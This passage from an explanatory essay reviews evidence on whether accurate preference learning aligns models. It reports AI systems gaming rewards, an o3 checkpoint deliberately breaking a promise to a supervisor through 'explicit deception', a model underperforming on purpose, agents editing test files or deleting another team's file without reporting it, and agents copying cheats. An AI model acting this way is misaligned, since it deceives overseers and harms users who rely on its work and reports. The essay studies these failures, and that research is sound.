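They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their rerun does not fully support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. By their own definition, the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full passages, so the new model or the new prompt may have been responsible. The full passages clearly affected whether the policy learned to answer correctly.

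According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the reward models' flaws were intentional, since real evaluators also work with limited information. The critics answer that the original paper doesn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other ways to check an argument. A table in the paper's appendix does omit the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably have taken this for shorthand.

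Two of the original findings still have some value as evidence. The human evaluators had the full passage, even if three minutes was not long enough to read it carefully, so the policy's arguments worked on people who could check them. When the researchers trained policies directly on whether the output was correct, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. The policy therefore seems to have learned to mislead because of the flawed rewards, not because of reinforcement learning as such.

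The question experiments therefore show that a policy can learn to persuade people if its reward is computed without the information needed to check the facts. They are weak evidence that RLHF does this when developers set it up sensibly. The rerun supports the optimistic argument, because the policy improved once it and its reward model had the relevant information. The programming result is less settled, because the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. They did not repeat any of the tests with human evaluators either.

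### Tweets that people engage with but do not want

Social media companies were optimizing for people's predicted choices long before chatbots existed. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for two minutes. In Gabriel's terms, this is alignment with revealed preferences.

The ranking worked by that standard, since Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a timeline that showed the newest tweets first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied its other effects in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that each user would have seen in each timeline. The users then rated these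 tweets in random order, without being told which timeline they came from.

The engagement ranking picked tweets that expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the newest-first timeline, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets than after reading the newest ones. Users gave the political tweets picked by the ranking a score 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. By the usual conventions of social science, the effect on anger is medium-sized and the others are small.

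Over all tweets, however, users said they slightly preferred the ones chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, although the ranking gave them less of what they said they wanted in politics.

This is a failure of step (c), since what people engage with differs from what they say they want to see. Predicting clicks and replies more accurately would not remove that difference. But the study cannot show whether more accurate predictions led to angrier tweets, because it compares an engagement ranking with no ranking, rather than with a less accurate engagement ranking.

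Asking people what they want is also only a partial solution. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's own ratings. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. That rule depends on a judgment about what is good for public debate, which did not come from the users' ratings.

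The users were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one differs from scrolling. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, while experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other party.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) studied what happens when a model learns to sound like a lawyer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They wrote the reward by hand, without using people's preferences. It was a weighted sum of the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, each measured relative to the model's answers before training, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

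On 320 questions that the model had not trained on, citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer and legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08. The average answer grew from 107 words to 193. Accuracy fell from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.07.

Accuracy far below chance on yes-or-no questions suggests a cause other than bad legal reasoning. The model had to end each response with a line giving its answer, and a missing line counted as wrong. The share of responses with this line fell from 90% before training to 11% after. When the model did give an answer, it was right 56% of the time before training and 66% after. But the 66% is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test set accuracy on answered questions fell after training.

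Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they offer a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward. The proof shows less than that, because it assumes that a response can be equally long and full of legal language with or without an answer. Under that assumption, both responses earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour leaving the answer out.

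The length limit is the more likely explanation. The experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so an answer at the end would often have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

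Either way, the model was exploiting a reward that left out the point of the task. The experiment did not test any of the four steps, because it had no learned preference model whose accuracy could be assessed. But it illustrates how a check can fail along with the reward. The researchers had designed a score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. The researchers had also planned to screen for invented cases by checking whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses passed, although one unfamiliar name appeared five times.

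### What the cases can prove

These cases are often cited together as examples of Goodhart's law, but they bear on the argument about accuracy in quite different ways.

| Case | What the system optimized | Learned from people's preferences? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Predicted choices of raters | Yes | Step (a): poor predictions on new outputs |
| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including thumbs | At least partly | Step (c): users liked flattery |
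| Questions about passages | Predicted judgments or votes | Yes, but without the passage | Step (c), or missing information |
| Programs | Passing two easy tests | No, but modelled on evaluators' habits | Step (c): evaluators' tests were too easy |
| Twitter | Predicted engagement | From behaviour, not stated wishes | Step (c): engagement differed from wishes |
| Legal questions | Citations, legal terms and length | No | Reward ignored correctness |

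Only the summaries experiment isolates the effect of optimizing harder against a learned preference model, because the researchers kept the reward model fixed and varied the strength of optimization. This makes it the best evidence here that better optimization can lead to worse behaviour. The question experiments also used learned reward models, but those models lacked information that any sensible developer would have given them.

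The other cases mostly involve a badly chosen signal. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, engagement and easy tests all record something real about people, but it was the wrong thing to maximize. A defender of preference learning can fairly reply that these are arguments for collecting better data, but in doing so gives up the claim that accuracy is enough.

None of the five cases shows that accuracy itself does harm. In the summaries experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their main reward models with an earlier one trained on about three quarters as much data. At their best, all of these models gave better summaries than ROUGE, which also predicted raters' choices less accurately. Other experiments that varied accuracy, such as those by Malik and colleagues, generally found that greater accuracy helped or made little difference.

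These cases also don't show how common such failures are. People write about failures because they are striking, and nobody publishes a list of all the training runs in which scores and outcomes rose together. Sahoo and Shenk designed a reward that was likely to fail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its posts describe only one that it had to withdraw.

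But the known cases could also understate the problem. A failure comes to light only if someone has a measure that does not share the reward's flaws, such as an answer key or a survey of what users want. OpenAI had no such measure for the April update before its release, and noticed the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. If an update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, users might have liked it and the test results might have been just as good, so OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw it.

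## Can a model know what people want and still not act on it?

A chatbot that gives bad answers may have all the information it needs to give good ones. Suppose a developer trains a policy on the ibuprofen votes until it almost always gives answer A, which wrongly says the combination is safe. If someone asks the same model what a pharmacist would say, it might still explain the kidney risk correctly. Training changed which answer the model gives, but it did not necessarily erase what the model had learned about drugs or what people want from a painkiller.

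A model represents a human wish if it can predict or describe that wish accurately. The wish guides the model if the model would behave differently on learning that the wish had changed, with everything else the same. Step (d) of the argument for reward accuracy requires that people's wishes guide the model, including in situations that training did not cover. Predicting people's approval more accurately guarantees only that the model represents their wishes.

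### A dispute about GPT-4

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for warning about advanced AI, had long argued that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down as a machine's goal. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett asked whether MIRI's leading figures should now consider alignment easier than they had thought, since GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. GPT-4 usually gives a sensible judgment when a developer asks it how good an outcome is. Its judgments come close to the function nobody could write by hand, and developers can use them as a reward.

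Barnett stressed that he was not claiming that MIRI had predicted AIs would fail to understand human values. MIRI researchers replied that they had expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and had worried about whether it would act on that understanding.

The two sides were partly discussing different steps. Barnett's evidence mostly concerns the standard that developers can put into training. If GPT-4 can flag answer A as dangerous for a rater, the raters' standard moves closer to what users intend, which helps with step (c). MIRI's reply concerns what the trained system does with the standard, which is step (d).

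Barnett's evidence is still relevant despite this reply. A usable judge of outcomes keeps a machine from causing disaster by pursuing a crudely written goal to the letter, at least until someone optimizes too hard against the judge. GPT-4 also mostly followed moral constraints as well as describing them, which is evidence about behaviour. But that evidence doesn't show why GPT-4 followed them, or therefore when it might stop.

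### What reward does to a policy

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on reward need not be trying to get reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would take the reward without eating the pizza rather than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

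Training need not produce agents like this. With an algorithm such as PPO, the policy does not receive the reward while it generates text. The algorithm uses the reward only afterwards, to strengthen whatever computation produced the above-average outputs. If that computation did not involve thinking about reward, strengthening it has no particular tendency to create such thinking.

In a note added in 2023, Turner explained that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which learn without planning ahead in a model of the world. Another reader posted a question in response, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, an algorithm that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward does choose actions because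 of their reward.

Most preference training falls within Turner's limits, but language models complicate his argument in another way. Their training data includes a great deal of text about graders and rewards, and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. If reasoning about the grader raises a model's score, PPO will reinforce it like any other behaviour that does so. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking is not automatic, but only experiments can show whether it arises.

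The same reasoning counts against the optimistic case for step (d). If training does not install reward as a goal, it does not automatically install what the reward stood for either. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with an agent that played a simple video game. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason.

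The reward in this game recorded with perfect accuracy whether the agent had collected the coin. But in the training levels, running right and seeking the coin led to the same place and earned the same reward. A better value function would not have helped, because it would have predicted equal reward for both. The agent's mistake became visible only when the coin was somewhere else.

Developers can fix this problem by moving the coin around during training, so that running right no longer reliably earns the reward. The fix is much harder to apply when a model has learned to follow the grader itself, because a policy that does whatever the grader rewards will still earn the reward wherever developers put the coin.

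### When pleasing the grader and serving people look alike

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. The grader might be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a monitor that watches a deployed system. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it doesn't consider the grader. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

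Suppose the grader rewards what the developer intends on 90 of 100 coding tasks and rewards an unwanted shortcut on the other 10.

| Policy | Tasks that earn the reward | Tasks done as the developer intends |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the developer's intent | 90 | 100 |
| Follows the grader, but guesses at random where the two differ | 95 | 95 |
| Follows the grader and predicts it perfectly | 100 | 90 |

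With a more accurate estimate of the grader, the reward-seeking policy earns 5 more rewards and does 5 fewer tasks as intended. The policy that always does what the developer intends gets the lowest score. All three policies do the same thing on the 90 tasks where the grader and developer agree, so they cannot be told apart by their scores on those tasks.

Suppose the developers improve the grader until it rewards the intended behaviour on all 100 tasks. Every policy in the table then earns every reward and does every task as intended. This is a real gain, but it also removes the only tasks on which the policies behaved differently. As Højmark and colleagues point out, even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could go wrong in situations where nobody is grading or where the grader no longer has any leverage. Better reward accuracy can therefore fix behaviour wherever the grade affects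 what the model does, but it doesn't determine what the model will do elsewhere.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit them. They did this to test whether auditors could discover the hidden objective. The model had learned accurate information about its graders, but used it to behave in ways people didn't want from a chatbot.

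Some people who helped develop preference learning worry that ordinary training may produce models that know what people want but don't act on it. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, warned in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

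A model can act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning can miss them. In tests, two training checkpoints (saved versions) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about the grader and measure whether its behaviour changes to match.

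Researchers can teach a model a false claim about what people or graders prefer by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the claim as true. They avoid putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. The documents describe only the preferences and never show an AI acting on them, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour.

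A single belief would be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents claim that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

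grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. The team also measured two other coding-style choices with no right answer, and tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and between the grader and a fictional European law. They usually report the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, because a rate that starts there has little room to move.

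To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. The documents may also have made the grader's preferences more persuasive, which would make the method overstate reward-seeking in any single model. This bias would matter less when comparing two models that had read the same documents.

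A second check used two open models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding them for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. The documents contained nothing about editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than that one trick.

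### A promise that depended on the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run intended to improve o3's capabilities, which included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of users, leadership and European law grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints might have learned the documents better, which would magnify an existing lean towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and found that none adequately explained the increase.

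Coding style has no moral weight, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot complete the work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| What the documents claim | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
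| Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from 0.7 to 4.2. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly acted against what it had learned about the leadership's wishes, lying when the leadership supposedly wanted honesty and keeping its word when the leadership supposedly wanted results. Neither a general tendency to finish tasks nor a general tendency to be honest can explain this.

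In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, describes its plan as "explicit deception", makes the promise and breaks it. The model evidently had the relevant information about what its developers wanted but acted against their wishes. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

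The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. The claim that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, cutting the rate to 9%. This is good news for a developer who wants honest behaviour, as long as the model believes that someone is grading honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions than before it read the documents, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

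### How far do the o3 results reach?

The experiments used o3 checkpoints that had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might have made the model follow its developers or taught it that graders reward honesty, and the two would look the same in ordinary use. In earlier experiments that Højmark and colleagues cite, alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

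The trend was clear on short Python problems and on code style in the promise task, but weaker and mixed on moral dilemmas and realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks. All the evidence about change during training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

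Models may also recognize the test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should choose what users prefer because graders will reward that choice, yet the test would count this as serving users. In another, a model treats the stated grader preference as a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership. Teaching models beliefs through documents was supposed to reduce this problem, but a more capable model might notice that the beliefs were implanted. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model does not seek reward.

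The fine-tuning itself can have odd effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes teaching Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that it had already lost them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't smart enough to do well. The researchers did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so some of the differences between the two models may have other causes.

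The results also don't show why a model follows the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval now to protect some later aim, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second would be much more dangerous, because such a model would have no reason to behave once graders lost power over it. The team thinks current models are probably closer to the first kind, but its measurements fit both. It suggests testing for the second by changing what a model believes about the graders' power as well as their preferences.

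*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence on what a reward-seeking model does without a grader. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated tests, the model was willing to take seriously harmful actions to get a high score. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour could not earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or plans to obtain reward beyond the current task.

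This counts against the idea that a reward-seeker must behave badly as soon as nobody is grading, since much of the model's ordinary helpfulness evidently survived. But the researchers also found it very hard to detect that anything was wrong using normal behavioural evaluations.

### What can falling misbehaviour show?

Some recent measurements look much better. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.

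Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that models from those two companies took the seven best places, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in shared storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

These figures compare models with one another and do not follow any model over time. Not all of the newest models do well. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan tested in November, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Still, OpenAI's models show signs of real improvement. In June 2026, the evaluator METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, as Højmark and colleagues note. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so their rates are not directly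 comparable. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

A low rate of cheating is valuable whatever its cause, because users are better off with agents that don't delete other people's files. Its value as evidence about step (d) depends on what a reward-seeking model would have done in the same test. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If developers get better at catching and penalizing cheating, reward-seeking models will cheat less too.

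Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to follow intent or to follow the grader, and expects an intent-following model to pass a cheating test 99% of the time. If a grader-following model expected a reward for cheating and would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model follows intent from 50% to 83%. If the grader-following model expected a penalty for cheating and would pass 98% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at about 50%.

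Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a model is less likely to have learned the right answers to them. But a model can still recognize the kind of situation in which developers penalize cheating. Low cheating rates on such tests are therefore better evidence against crude reward-seeking, in which a model exploits any loophole it sees, than against careful reward-seeking, in which it avoids cheating where it expects a penalty.

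How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The agents then worked on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

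Vaid also varied only the label on the cheat, which is roughly like changing a model's beliefs about the grader. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted". Fewer copied one labelled "rejected", as one would expect if agents respond to what the checker allows. But most still did, so they were not simply calculating what would earn approval. Some may have been imitating their teammates, much as the coin-collecting agent ran right out of habit. A model can fail to act on what people want without pursuing reward.

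## How should a claim of better alignment from preference learning be checked?

Papers and model releases rarely test directly whether a model acts on what people want. They usually report that a reward model became more accurate, that reward rose during training, that a method better separates chosen from rejected answers, or that a new model wins more comparisons. All four can be true of a model that serves people worse than its predecessor.

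### "Our reward model is more accurate"

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team, for example, reported that its reward model scored 95% on RewardBench. That score measures how often the model agreed with RewardBench's labels on RewardBench's answers. How relevant it is to any other use depends on who supplied the labels and who wrote the answers.

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test for reward models that help train simulated counsellors in cognitive behavioural therapy. In each pair of replies, the preferred one is what the counsellor said in an existing case, either real or simulated. The rejected one came from a language model told to include a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client.

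Three licensed practitioners judged 200 pairs and picked the benchmark's preferred reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time. Their majority agreed with the benchmark on 96% of pairs, and they were unanimous on 84%. Together, these figures imply that all three practitioners favoured the benchmark's rejected reply on about 4% of pairs. A reward model that always sided with their majority would score about 96%, and a higher score would mean agreeing with the benchmark on some pairs where most of the practitioners didn't.

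A bigger worry is that a reward model might do well on this test partly by distinguishing case records from language models' writing, which doesn't help it compare two replies by the same policy. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of unusual length, which takes away one clue. They also found that higher scores went with better counselling replies, but they tested this with best-of-n, where accuracy predicts results best. A developer who plans to train a policy should also measure accuracy on that policy's own outputs, early and late in training, and check any reasons the reward model gives.

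Calibration should also be checked, because accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model is confident to the right degree. When a calibrated model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, raters choose that answer 73% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy, so it is worth measuring separately. Even a well-calibrated model can make errors that cancel out on average. In their weather example, forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are right on average, but it rains on 20% of such days under one weather pattern and 40% under another.

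To check a claim that a reward model has learned what serves users best on average, the developer also needs to know who expressed each preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that this information is necessary even with only two answers and two types of user.

### "Reward rose during training"

A rising reward curve shows that the optimization is working, but training can raise almost any score, including one that has little to do with what people want.

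Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings. An AI judge passed or failed the explanations. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because it led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The revision changed the prompt, not the model's weights, but a reward curve from reinforcement learning could rise for the same reason.

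Developers can test a rise in reward by treating it as a prediction about raters. If the trained policy's answers score 2 points above the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer them 88% of the time. A few hundred new comparisons would show whether they do. If raters prefer the new answers only 60% of the time, and the reward model was well calibrated before training, most of the rise came from the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their summaries. Developers need to repeat it as training continues, in case overoptimization has begun.

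Wahi describes an easier check for whether a system has found the hidden answers: plant a test case whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. Ordinary reasoning should not produce that answer, so a system that gives it may have found the hidden answers. It could also have matched by coincidence, so a match is a reason to investigate. These cases should not count towards the main score.

### "Our method separates chosen from rejected answers better"

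The original DPO paper claimed that the method "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred response". *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

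On one dataset, four well-known models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 40% and 42% of the time. This is partly because chosen answers tend to be longer, and every extra word lowers a text's probability. After an adjustment for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%. The researchers calculated that perfect optimization of the models' training objectives would typically have given between 73% and 99%. Two of the four models were trained with RLHF, so the shortfall isn't limited to DPO.

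DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose the starting policy is 100 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, and β = 0.1. The loss on this pair starts at 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times more likely relative to the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.58 and DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the policy is still ten times as likely to write the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the loss below which the policy favours the chosen answer. Here that threshold is 0.49. If the rejected answer starts out e⁵⁰ times as likely, which is possible with long answers, the threshold is 0.007.

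In practice, training rarely reverses a model's ranking of a pair. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

DPO may still improve models despite this, since a policy might never write either of the two answers in a pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs were still improving. Rafailov and colleagues then found that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward was no better a guide to the win rate than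 ranking accuracy.

The gap between the preferred and rejected answers can grow even as both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the data. A paper that reports a larger gap should therefore also report both probabilities and human judgements of new answers from the trained policy.

### "Our model wins more comparisons"

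A win rate at least measures answers that the policy writes, but judges respond to length and style as well as substance. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length changes the result. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50.0% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

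Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the instruction

Setting the length effect to zero estimates the win rate a model would have if both models' answers were equally long. The detailed version of GPT-4 then scores 51.6% and the concise one 41.9%. The corrected ranking also matches the public votes on Chatbot Arena better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

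The correction can remove too much or too little. Some long answers win because they contain something useful, and the correction may take away part of that advantage. It also doesn't adjust for lists, headings or a friendly tone. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters may focus on surface features too, so matching their votes more closely doesn't prove that a bias is gone.

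Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 shows how much a Chatbot Arena score can depend on the version of a model that voters see. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave Llama 4 Maverick a score of 1417, which an "experimental chat version" had earned. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the published comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

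The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the "results were fudged a little bit". The drop doesn't measure style bias, because the two versions may have differed in more than style, but it does mean that the published score was not evidence about the model Meta released.

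Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before that release. They argue that companies gain an unfair advantage if they can test many versions and publish only the best score. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

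LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. It estimates that picking the luckiest of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. The study's simulation suggested a much larger effect, but LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that result depends entirely on how different the researchers assumed the versions were. LMArena seems to be right that luck alone matters little.

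Score gaps between versions can also reflect real differences. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although their margins of error also overlap slightly. A company that picks the version voters like best is doing best-of-n with the voters as the reward model. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, LMArena defends this as "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. That is true only as far as votes track what people want, which is step (c) again.

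*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well models do in long, consequential tasks. This seems a little too harsh, since voters do notice some wrong answers. Arena also now measures more than votes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that it has added a separate alignment ranking, which checks whether models do things that users didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely say that they have finished a task.

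### When the judge resembles the reward model

A win rate is weaker evidence if the judge has the same biases as the reward model used to train the policy. Suppose the quality and style of a policy's answers are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is their sum. The highest-scoring answer out of 64 is on average 1.7 points above a typical answer in both quality and style. A judge that ignores style would measure a gain of 1.7, while a judge with the reward model's bias would measure 3.3. If the answers didn't differ in quality, the biased judge would still measure a gain of 2.3.

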